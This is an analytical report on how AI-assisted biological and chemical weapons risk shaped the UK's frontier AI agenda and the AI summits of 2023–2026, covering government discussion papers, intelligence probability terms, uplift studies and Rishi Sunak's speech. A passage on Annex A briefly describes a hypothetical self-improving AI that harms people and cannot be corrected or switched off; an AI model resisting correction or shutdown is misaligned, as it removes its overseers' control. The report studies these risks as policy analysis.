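# Biological and chemical weapons risk in the UK's frontier AI agenda and the AI summits, 2023–2026

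## The summits, the documents and the terms

Governments held four international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The British government convened the first. In the weeks before it, ministers warned that the most advanced AI models might help people make biological or chemical weapons, and they built part of the agenda around that danger. Later hosts had other priorities, and the event's title changed to reflect them.

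| Summit | Dates | Host | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration; Chair's Summary |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (made by companies) |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
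| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

Sources give different dates for the New Delhi summit, depending on what they count. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) dates the whole event to 16–21 February, while Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 18 and 19 February. In the official text of the declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the participants say they gathered on 19 February.

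None of these declarations is legally binding. Unlike a treaty, a summit declaration records what governments affirm and intend, and a government that later ignores it breaks no law. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the Indian text "a nonbinding agreement", and the declaration's signatories wrote of "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The companies' promises at Seoul are also voluntary.

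The summits also produced institutions and documents. After Bletchley, a minister told the UK Parliament about two of the results. One was a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, which became the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The other was the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The government founded it in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

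Companies produced two kinds of document, safety policies and safety frameworks. A safety policy is the statement of safety practice that a company published at the UK's request before Bletchley in 2023. A safety framework is a document, promised by companies at Seoul in 2024, in which a company sets thresholds and says what it will do when a model nears them. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a company or government says it requires extra safeguards or a halt. The Seoul texts use "severe risk" to mean the gravest harms from frontier AI. The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives help with chemical or biological weapons as an example.

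### Frontier AI

The British government chose the term "frontier AI" for the systems it was worried about. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now.

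In practice, "frontier AI" meant large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous quantities of it and can then write, explain, translate and program. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, one of the discussion papers for the summit, cites the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) as examples. It excludes powerful "narrow" systems, which are built for a single task or a small set of tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

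British officials did not take that position everywhere. In their introduction to the summit, they acknowledged that "a small number" of the worst harms might come from very specific narrow systems. The governments at Bletchley went further in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which includes "relevant specific narrow AI" in the frontier if its capabilities could cause harm. This matters because narrow models are one of the two ways in which AI might contribute to a biological weapon.

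### The weapons and the law

Security agencies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN, but most of the summit texts that mention weapons name only chemical and biological ones. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, give a reason why biology in particular attracts attention. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, vast facilities and tightly regulated supply chains, none of which AI supplies, whereas biological weapons work overlaps with ordinary medicine, agriculture and commercial biotechnology. But they complain that the focus on biology crowds out other dangers, such as AI in nuclear command and control.

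International law already bans biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids them to help anyone else do so, but it has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague carries out inspections under it. Both conventions define the banned weapons by purpose rather than by a closed list of substances, so newly designed agents are not exempt. Both bind states, which must then prohibit the same conduct by people under their jurisdiction.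 UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, applies to every UN member, including those outside the conventions. Each must refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, outlaw their attempts and control the related materials.

Anyone who built such a weapon with a chatbot's help would therefore commit a crime in any country that has implemented these obligations. But none of the three instruments mentions AI or sets out duties for a company whose model helped. The summit texts and the company documents concern that gap.

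### Two routes to harm

The usual way of dividing the problem comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a June 2023 article by Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher at Oxford. It distinguishes two kinds of tool, which would help two kinds of people.

On the first route, a general-purpose language model advises a novice. Much of what the novice would want to know is already published, and a search engine can find some of it. A language model can also combine many sources, explain them in terms a beginner understands, raise points the beginner did not know to ask about, and help when an experiment goes wrong. Sandbrink expected the main effect to be wider access to existing capabilities. He also worried that if laboratory work merely seems easier, more groups may attempt it, which would raise the chance that one succeeds.

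In the second route, a biological design tool helps an expert. Sandbrink introduced the term for systems that learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents. In wider use, it covers specialised biological models generally, including those that predict protein structure. The fear is that a capable scientist or a state programme could make something worse than anything available today. States have sometimes found biological weapons unattractive. Sandbrink recounts that the United States left the ones it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops, and that Iraq never used its own, probably in part because it doubted they would work. Better design might weaken such doubts.

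Sandbrink used a grid to compare the risks with and without language models and design tools. With neither kind of tool, few people can obtain dangerous agents and fewer still can cause harm on a large scale. Language models alone would let more people do what a few can already do, while design tools alone would raise the maximum harm those few could cause. With both, more people could cause that greater harm, for instance because a language model lets a non-specialist operate a design tool in plain English. Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative".

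The two routes pose different problems for a government. In 2023 a handful of companies built the leading language models, and a minister could invite them all to one meeting. Design tools came from universities as well as firms, often with code that anyone could download for free, and they have since multiplied. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The count covers tools of every kind and gives little indication of how many are dangerous, but commitments from a dozen or two large companies seem unlikely to reach most of them. Sandbrink's preferred safeguard, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would apply to both routes because it comes at the point where a design has to be made into something physical.

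### From wanting a weapon to using one

Someone who gets accurate and dangerous information from a model would still need to build and deliver a weapon. Bajema and Zarka divide that path into five stages: research and development, acquisition of materials and equipment, production at a useful scale, weaponisation (turning the material into something that functions as a weapon), and delivery to a target. A successful programme has to manage all five, and competence at one stage does not guarantee competence at the next.

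The experts whom Bajema and Zarka consulted expected AI to help most in the early stages of a biological programme, where the work is mostly reading, modelling and design. They expected much less help in the middle and later stages, partly because legitimate industry has little reason to do that kind of work, so there is little data for a model to learn from. A design that looks promising in simulation may also fail in the laboratory, or succeed there and fail at scale. The people involved must do all this in secret, with limited money, and without poisoning or infecting themselves.

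Much of the remaining difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in text. Bajema and Zarka see this as a central limit on what AI can contribute. Many of their interviewees thought that someone who needs a chatbot to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

That is a fair point against a model that only supplies a document, but it has less force against one that answers questions throughout a project. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of using a pipette, and on-screen advice can hardly replace it, though capable laboratory robots might. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that could be written down but haven't been. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. A well-informed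 assistant could plausibly supply a good part of the last two.

The standard historical case, Aum Shinrikyo, fits either reading. The Japanese cult, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. The scientist leading that effort had a doctorate in virology and, for part of the work, the relevant written protocols, but he failed. One can conclude that information is not enough even for a trained scientist. Sandbrink concludes that tailored advice and help with troubleshooting might have enabled him to succeed, though he acknowledges that the cult had other reasons for failing.

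Bajema and Zarka argue that writers on AI and biology focus on what people could do and neglect what they would choose to do. Terrorists have mostly preferred guns and explosives, which are easier to get and to control, and few innovate. This makes an attack less likely, but that is less reassuring when a single attempt could be catastrophic, which is why Sandbrink takes seriously a scenario he describes as unlikely.

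Bajema and Zarka relied on expert judgement because there are few historical cases and little data. Over a year they ran a survey, interviews and a workshop, chiefly with specialists who advise governments. They looked five to ten years ahead and concluded that AI had so far brought "evolution" rather than revolution. They warned that this assessment could change quickly, and several generations of models have been released since they published it in September 2025.

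A more direct test is to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with existing tools such as web search. (Bajema and Zarka use the word only for novices, and speak of "raising the ceiling" for experts.) A chatbot that recites a textbook may produce an alarming transcript but very little uplift, because the textbook was already available. To show uplift, a researcher needs a second group to attempt the same task without the model. The editions of the Safety Report draw on such studies, most of which came later.

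### How the worry became public

AI's potential to help design chemical weapons first drew wide notice through an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company. In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited the company to speak about how its technology might be misused, which its scientists had never considered. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts how they took software that normally avoided toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000, including a known nerve agent and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The scientists published the result in March 2022 with co-authors who included Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in international security at King's, and called it a wake-up call for their field. Nobody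 made any of the molecules, so the exercise stopped within the first of the five stages. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) considered the alarm unreasonable, given how many chemical warfare agents already exist. The UK's discussion paper on frontier AI later left out narrow tools of this kind.

Claims about chatbots and pathogens followed in the first half of 2023, after ChatGPT had introduced the public to language models. The best known came from a one-hour classroom exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and gather general leads on how someone might obtain them. Sandbrink, who cited the exercise that June, noted that it had no comparison group looking for the same information on the internet. The exercise therefore showed that a chatbot would discuss the subject with a beginner, but not how much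 it added to what the beginner could have found online.

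## The UK government's three discussion papers of October 2023

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a discussion paper on frontier AI with two annexes, A and B. All three documents mention weapons, but they had different authors, relied on different evidence and covered different time horizons. A reader who treats them as a single assessment can come away more alarmed than any one of them warrants.

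The main paper is the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), which has no named author. Its subtitle, which calls it a paper "on the need for further research into AI risk", also states its conclusion. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI. None of the eight was best known for work on biology or weapons. Officials said that the paper was not government policy and did not represent the experts' views.

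The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). Between April and September 2023, the office consulted more than 50 experts, many from universities and several from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials from across government also contributed, including some from the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Annex A opens with a disclaimer that it is not a statement of government policy.

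Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, has no such line in its web edition. It names no authors and draws on intelligence assessments as well as research, expert opinion and public material. It reads like an intelligence product, with short numbered paragraphs and a fixed vocabulary for probability.

### One page on "dual use science"

"Dual use" describes knowledge or equipment that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The UK government gave the subject about one of the main paper's 29 pages, under the heading "Dual Use Science risks". It first said that frontier AI could help train scientists and speed up their work, then that the same abilities might help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. Before presenting any evidence, it acknowledged that experts disagree about how much AI will add to the risk.

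Officials wrote that language models could already supply scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions tailored to the user. They said the models also had some ability to design experiments and work out why one had failed, and did better with access to web search or specialised software. When connected to laboratory robots or a "cloud lab", an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely, the models could direct experiments themselves. Elsewhere in the paper, officials noted that the AI agents of 2023 struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops, so the robotic experiments were presumably demonstrations and not a dependable service.

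The paper was about general-purpose models, but officials also discussed biological design tools on this page because a language model can operate such a tool for a user. They wrote that narrow tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions, and that many were open source, which makes safeguards hard to impose. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by an association of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, makes the same argument about language models operating these tools in more detail. A user often has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the results. An AI agent could help at every stage without advancing biology. Nearly three years after the government's paper, the Forum wrote only that agents "may" lower these barriers.

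Under "projected capabilities", the UK government expected models with more knowledge, better reasoning and a greater capacity for complex plans. Some experts also thought that generated images and video would make experimental instructions easier to follow, which might help to convey some tacit knowledge. However, the government said it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this.

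That sentence is in an odd place. It applies at least as strongly to the claims about current models, which come two paragraphs earlier. Anyone who stopped reading after "current capabilities" would have learned that a chatbot can give laboratory guidance, but not that nobody had measured whether the guidance helped. (Researchers have since run such comparisons.)

Officials judged that current systems had a "still limited" effect on biological and chemical security. They thought models posed the most risk where the supply chains for biological and chemical materials were already weak. They also thought that significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained, though advances in AI and laboratory automation might soon lower some of them. The page gives no probability, casualty estimate or date more precise than the "near future". If officials were right about supply chains, the obvious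 remedy is better control of materials, such as the DNA screening that Sandbrink favoured, but they made no recommendation there.

Two sentences just before this page make stronger claims than anything on it. In the first, which introduces the risks of misuse, the UK government wrote that frontier AI may help bad actors "design biological or chemical weapons". The evidence that follows is instead about language models giving advice, troubleshooting and controlling equipment. The ability to design proteins belongs to narrow tools, which the paper otherwise excludes. In the second sentence, the government wrote that frontier AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. Officials took that judgement from Annex B, where it covers attacks of every kind, from fraud to hacking. Placed directly after a mention of weapons, it could be read as saying that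 AI will almost certainly help novices to build them, which neither document claims.

Officials mentioned weapons once more in the main paper, in the pages on loss of control. They listed weapons design among the fields in which future AI agents might surpass human experts, as part of a danger they called "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

### What the footnotes contain

Six of the seventeen footnotes to the introduction to misuse and the page on dual-use science cite the same document, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction. The UK government relied on it for the claims that models can supply laboratory instructions and design experiments, and also for the disagreement among experts and the barriers that remain. The case for concern and the case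 for caution therefore both rested largely on one report, which the footnotes describe as "forthcoming" and which readers could not look up when the government cited it.

Another footnote supports the statement that "studies have shown" that AI systems may explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials. It cites only one study, a 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues on the classroom exercise with chatbots, which covered pathogens but not chemicals. The exercise had no comparison group. A careful reader could infer that officials had this in mind when they mentioned web search, but the officials didn't connect the two.

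On laboratory work, officials cited ChemCrow, a language model that Bran and colleagues had equipped with chemistry software, three times: for the value of added tools, for the ability to direct specialised AI systems, and for the prospect that general models will one day have such abilities built in. They cited a paper by Boiko and colleagues for the control of laboratory robots. Both papers describe what specialists could get a system to do, and a novice might manage much less with it. Most of the other notes refer to protein tools, such as AlphaFold2 and RFdiffusion, which their makers intended for medicine and basic biology.

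This is a weak basis for a warning about weapons, but it is adequate for the officials' conclusion that the subject needed more research. The remaining source was Annex B, which drew on intelligence that nobody outside government could inspect.

### Annex B and the meaning of "almost certainly"

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, the probability yardstick, so that words such as "likely" mean the same thing to writer and reader. The UK government published the scale with Annex B.

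| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The annex covers the period "to 2025" and at one point refers to the next 18 months, which from October 2023 would end in April 2025. The period is short because the field was moving fast and experts could not agree on how to measure it. The annex excludes military uses of AI, and therefore state weapons programmes, and focuses on criminals, activists and terrorists.

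"Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025" sorted the risks into three overlapping domains. Digital risks, such as hacking and fraud, were the most likely and would do the most damage before 2025. Risks to politics and society, such as large-scale deception, would grow to be just as significant. Physical risks would "likely" rise too, but this category covered AI failing or being attacked inside infrastructure and buildings, not weapons. The order makes sense because a fraudster can use a model's output directly, while a would-be poisoner with good instructions still needs the ingredients.

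Annex B listed "weapon instruction" last among six significant risks, but did not say that the list was ranked. It warned that generative AI can assemble knowledge about physical attacks for violent groups and individuals, including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The main paper's page on dual-use science did not mention radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and Annex B gave no reason for adding them. Annex B said that leading companies were building safeguards, but that these varied in how well they worked. It expected other obstacles to persist, such as the need for components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge. But it said those obstacles had been shrinking, and that generative AI "could accelerate this trend".

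That item uses none of the yardstick's terms. "Can" and "could" are not on the scale, so a reader learns that the danger exists but not how probable the analysts thought it was. The analysts did give a probability in an earlier paragraph, on terrorism. They wrote that generative AI might help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment, funding, weapons development and planning, but that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to its use in sophisticated physical attacks. On the yardstick, that means a probability of at least 95%. This is the annex's only quantified statement about serious physical attacks. It is reassuring but modest, since an impediment slows people down and may not stop them.

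The annex has very little on the more expert route to a biological weapon. It describes a "realistic possibility", or a 40–50% chance, that generative AI would speed up some neighbouring technologies by 2025, and biotechnology is one of several it names. Any resulting increase in risk would "likely" come after 2025. This matches the main paper's assessment that current systems had a limited effect and later ones might have more.

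### One scenario out of five

Annex A looked further ahead, mainly through five scenarios for the world in 2030. The Government Office for Science offered them as exercises for policymakers, not as predictions. A later edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how the Office developed the original five. It started with five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 possible worlds. The Office discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

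Biological weapons appear in one of the UK government's five scenarios, "Unpredictable advanced AI". In it, open-source developers in the late 2020s combine several AI systems into highly capable autonomous agents and release them with few safeguards. Cyber-attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and more severe. In 2030, intelligence services begin to notice terrorist groups "trying to develop bioweapons using these tools". The scenario leaves open whether the groups succeed.

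Three features of the exercise limit what can be inferred from that sentence. The Office attached no probability to any scenario. It deliberately left out new government interventions, so that officials could test policies against each scenario, and it left out any largely benign future. The dangerous tools in this scenario come from open-source developers, but the Office's experts thought, on balance, that open-source models would not catch up with those of the leading laboratories. Promises from the large companies would not have prevented this scenario, because the terrorists in its version of 2030 do not use those companies' models.

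Annex A also considers existential risk, broadly the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The UK government's science office wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule this out, and that many experts thought it very unlikely. It described three routes that other writers had proposed:

- A self-improving system pursues its goals in ways that harm people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.
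- One company's model comes to control several essential systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- People hand over more and more control until they depend irreversibly on systems they do not understand.

None of these involves biological or chemical weapons. In the preceding paragraph, the Office mentioned weapons as one kind of system that an AI would have to control before it could threaten humanity. This refers to an AI taking control of existing weapons, not to a person using AI to make a pathogen. Annex A does not argue that an engineered pandemic could threaten human survival, though many people believe it could. The executive summary briefly mentions AI that is "misused", but does not explain how misuse could threaten human survival.

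### The annex that arrived late

The Government Office for Science promised a fuller account of the scenarios "shortly". Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the UK government did not add it to the discussion paper, as Annex C, until 28 April 2025, after two further summits. The Office acknowledged that it had developed the scenarios quickly, to be ready for Bletchley, and might have missed some evidence or points of view.

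Annex C rates the scenarios on scales from one to five, and the ratings show how extreme the bioweapons scenario, "Unpredictable advanced AI", was meant to be. It is the only scenario with the highest marks for capability and ease of access and the lowest for safety and global cooperation.

The Government Office for Science wrote that AI was already helping with biosecurity, for example with diagnostics, and that the same advances might assist "biological or chemical terrorist plots". Its example was the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment, though it added that nobody knew whether the molecules generated by the company's software would be toxic if someone made them. That software was a narrow tool, so the example is not evidence that a chatbot could help a terrorist. Throughout the main paper, too, officials used evidence about design tools, which was more concrete, even when they were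 writing about language models.

### How Gizmodo reported the warning

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, used the papers to make his own case about the dangers of AI in the week they came out. Gizmodo, an American technology website, wrote that "no good AI doomsday scenario" would be complete without the kind of weapons the main paper warned about. It illustrated the article with a microscope image of the bacterium that causes plague. The article compared the idea to the plot of an airport thriller and reported that, according to the paper, such stories might have some real validity.

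Gizmodo's tone was partly joking, but its account still differs greatly from the original. The page in question doesn't mention plague or any other pathogen, and it describes no attack. Gizmodo went from the proteins that narrow tools could already generate to what a future frontier model, connected to the internet, might do with that knowledge. Those elements are in the paper, but officials wrote that the narrow tools had generated only proteins with single, simple functions, and they judged the effect on security at the time to be small.

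Journalists could write an alarming article by quoting the papers accurately, because officials had linked frontier AI to the design of biological or chemical weapons in one short sentence and spread the qualifications over the page that followed. This was awkward for the UK government, which had worried about public alarm in the same set of documents. In Annex B it warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" might keep people from adopting useful technology, and in the main paper it named a loss of trust in AI as the overarching risk.

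### Annex B's forecasts against the record

The period that Annex B covered, "to 2025", is over even if it includes all of 2025. Its forecasts about technology were largely accurate. Annex B judged it unlikely that progress would slow and almost certain that companies would release larger, better models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, describes "an extraordinary pace of development". The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 models succeeded about half the time on software tasks rated at twelve hours on a widely used scale of task length. Annex B described it as uncertain whether better models would lead to much better practical applications by 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, which suggests that many people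 found practical uses for it.

They also expected private companies to keep their lead, and thought it "highly unlikely" that open-source models would overtake the best commercial ones. That seems to have held as well, as the Government Office for Science still treats open models as somewhat behind the frontier. But according to the Office, the Chinese company DeepSeek unexpectedly released a model in January 2025 that had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent on training, and China has since led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An open model can be dangerous without being the best if its safeguards are easy to remove. Annex B made much the same point in 2023.

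Another forecast was that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into what companies were doing. This was probably right, since full insight is a demanding standard. But the British government has gained insight since October 2023, because AISI has tested those 30 or so systems, including for their abilities in chemistry and biology.

Most of these were easy predictions. Few people in late 2023 expected AI companies to stop releasing better models, and an analyst who gives a 95% probability to something nearly everyone expects shows little skill by being right.

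The ranking of digital risks above the rest is harder to assess, because a proper check would need counts of incidents and losses for each kind of harm. The Government Office for Science wrote in 2026 that AI had already transformed cybersecurity, which is consistent with the ranking but does not prove it. The same edition lists AI's "dual-use scientific capabilities" and cyber-attacks among the risks that could cause significant harm even if models improved only modestly. This is a clearly stronger warning than the one in the summary of Annex A three years earlier, where the Office wrote only of lower barriers to "harmful information".

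The Government Office for Science also stated that AI systems had crossed "critical thresholds" in 2025 and now substantially increased the risk of severe misuse, citing a press release from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic knows its own models well but is not an independent judge of them, and the Office did not specify the kind of misuse. The statement also concerns what models might enable, not harm that anyone has done with them. Still, it goes well beyond the "still limited" assessment of October 2023, and it agrees with the main paper's expectation that the danger would come from the next generations of models.

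Nothing in this later evidence contradicts the judgement that physical supply chains would remain an impediment. But almost any outcome would have been consistent with that forecast. Supply chains would count as an impediment whether they stopped every plot or only delayed most of them, and the annex gave no estimate of how much protection they would provide. Years without an AI-assisted attack would not settle the matter either, because chemical and biological attacks by terrorists were rare long before chatbots were available.

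## Rishi Sunak's speech and the choice of weapons risk for the agenda

In April 2023, six months before the discussion papers, the government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. A minister later told Parliament that the money was meant to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI". Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, described the taskforce's job as safety research and advice on risks and opportunities. Neither description mentions weapons, but by late October Sunak was listing them first among the risks of AI.

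### From the Taskforce to the summit's scope

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was advising Sunak on the Taskforce, publicly linked AI to biological weapons on 5 June. "You can use AI today to create new recipes for bio weapons," he told TalkTV, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He added that the models expected within two years could pose biological or cyber threats that might kill many people, though not everyone. The Independent's *AI could 'kill many humans' within two years, warns Sunak adviser* appeared as Sunak was preparing to press Joe Biden on a plan to control AI.

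Clifford said that such headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. Some coverage was careless. When he was asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered "not zero", but Verdict, a business website, printed "zero". He had also been describing what models might make possible, not forecasting deaths. But he did make the claim about what people could do "today", and the reports give no example to support it. The closest public evidence was the classroom exercise with chatbots, which had produced general leads but no recipe.

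By September, biological risk was part of the Taskforce's official rationale. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples of the risks it would evaluate. A system approaching human skill at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that became better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". The second example sounds more like a biological design tool than a chatbot, though the Taskforce was building a team to test the leading companies' general-purpose models. The day the report was published, the Taskforce changed its name from "Foundation Model" to "Frontier AI", citing these risks. It also argued that a neutral third party had to test the models because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework", a phrase Sunak and his officials used for the rest of the autumn.

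The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited people from AI research and national security. Three of the seven initial members of its advisory board held security posts, among them the director of GCHQ. The others were Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a family doctor and Clifford. In June, the department that housed the Taskforce employed one researcher with frontier AI experience among roughly 1,500 civil servants. The partners the Taskforce named in September included a cybersecurity firm but no organisation devoted mainly to biosecurity. By 30 October it had 11 partners across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI, according to its chair (Hogarth, 2023). The government had therefore chosen biology as a leading example before it announced a specialist partner to study it.

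On 25 September the UK government published its introduction to the summit, limiting the meeting to the risks of misuse and of losing control over advanced systems. Misuse included cases where new AI capabilities help someone carry out "biological or cyber-attacks", develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. The government did not name chemical weapons, and it spoke of combating misuse by "non-state actors", which left governments' own weapons programmes out of the discussion. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, nonetheless gave the example of rogue nations, terrorists or zealots using frontier AI to create biological or chemical weapons when it explained the misuse category.

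The UK government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other forums, such as the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima process, and to each country's domestic policy. It denied that it was playing down these issues. It argued that the summit should deal with harms most likely to arise at the frontier and that nobody else was yet discussing. Officials thought that an AI model might need to be at the frontier to help with a biological attack, whereas a recruitment tool can be biased without using a frontier model.

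Officials were still dividing their attention between weapons and loss of control. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the summit would address the danger of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). The diplomats' draft communiqué of 16 October gave more space to misuse. It raised particular concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology and warned of "catastrophic" harm, according to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). They also reported that the European Commission wanted the agreed approach to match its own AI legislation, including its attention to cyber-attacks and loss of control.

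### The speech of 26 October

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, six days before the summit opened. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with optimism about eye scans and economic growth, then listed the dangers in this order:

1. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons.
2. Terrorist groups could use AI to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale.
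3. Criminals could exploit it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse.
4. In the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

Sunak led with weapons, the danger that needs the least explanation. Most people have to be told why a fraudster with a language model is a threat to national security, but not why a terrorist with a pathogen is. His order differs from the order of likelihood in Annex B, which put digital risks such as fraud and hacking first. It doesn't follow severity either, since the worst outcome comes last. Even the UK government's press release of the same day put cyber-attacks first among its examples of misuse by non-state actors.

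Just before the list, Sunak said that the government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis, including an assessment by the intelligence community, and that the reports contained "a stark warning". The analysts had attached no probability to the danger from chemical and biological weapons, although a listener could easily have concluded that British intelligence had ranked it first. They also acknowledged the limits of forecasting. The Herald quoted their warning of "significant potential for technological surprise", which is a reason to distrust calm predictions as well as alarming ones.

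Taken alone, Sunak's sentence about weapons is defensible. He said that AI "could" make them easier to build, and only if governments "get this wrong". But he didn't say how large the effect was, though the UK government's main discussion paper had called the current effect "still limited". He also said "build" where the paper's introduction to misuse said "design". The difference matters because a plotter runs into problems with materials, equipment and tacit knowledge at the building stage. The speech was short and for a general audience, but one clause saying that the effect was still small would have been enough.

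Sunak quoted the experts' statement on the risk of extinction from AI and then said that "this" was not a risk people needed "to be losing sleep over right now". He added that some experts thought it would never happen at all. Both remarks follow the passage on loss of control and most naturally refer to that. A few lines later he described "these risks" as uncertain and unlikely, which may or may not include weapons. He therefore gave no clear indication of how likely or how near the weapons risk was, though it came first on his list, and gave several for loss of control, which came last. The Herald's headline was nevertheless about loss of control.

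After describing these dangers, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He cited a general presumption in favour of innovation and the difficulty of writing sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. He announced the AI Safety Institute instead of a law. Others had already called for regulation. In June Labour's Lucy Powell had proposed licences for advanced AI on the model of medicines or nuclear power, and Clifford himself had told TalkTV that AI production needed regulation on a global scale.

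Sunak argued that companies should not mark their own homework, but without regulation the government's testers depended on those same companies for access, and he proposed no power to stop a release if a model failed. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute also criticised Sunak's reasoning in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), published that afternoon. He called the idea that people do not understand AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research into how the technology works and how to reduce its social harms. His point is persuasive for bias, where the research existed, but less so for weapons, because the government's own paper had just acknowledged that studies did not yet compare models with a web search.

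### Why the government chose this risk

Clifford, who had become one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official, set out the case to MPs on 8 November. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford said that private companies could not adequately test for some national security risks because they lacked knowledge of "the most extreme cyber, bio and other threats". He also said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious rival, but that with competitors in the market, each further month of testing would lose it customers.

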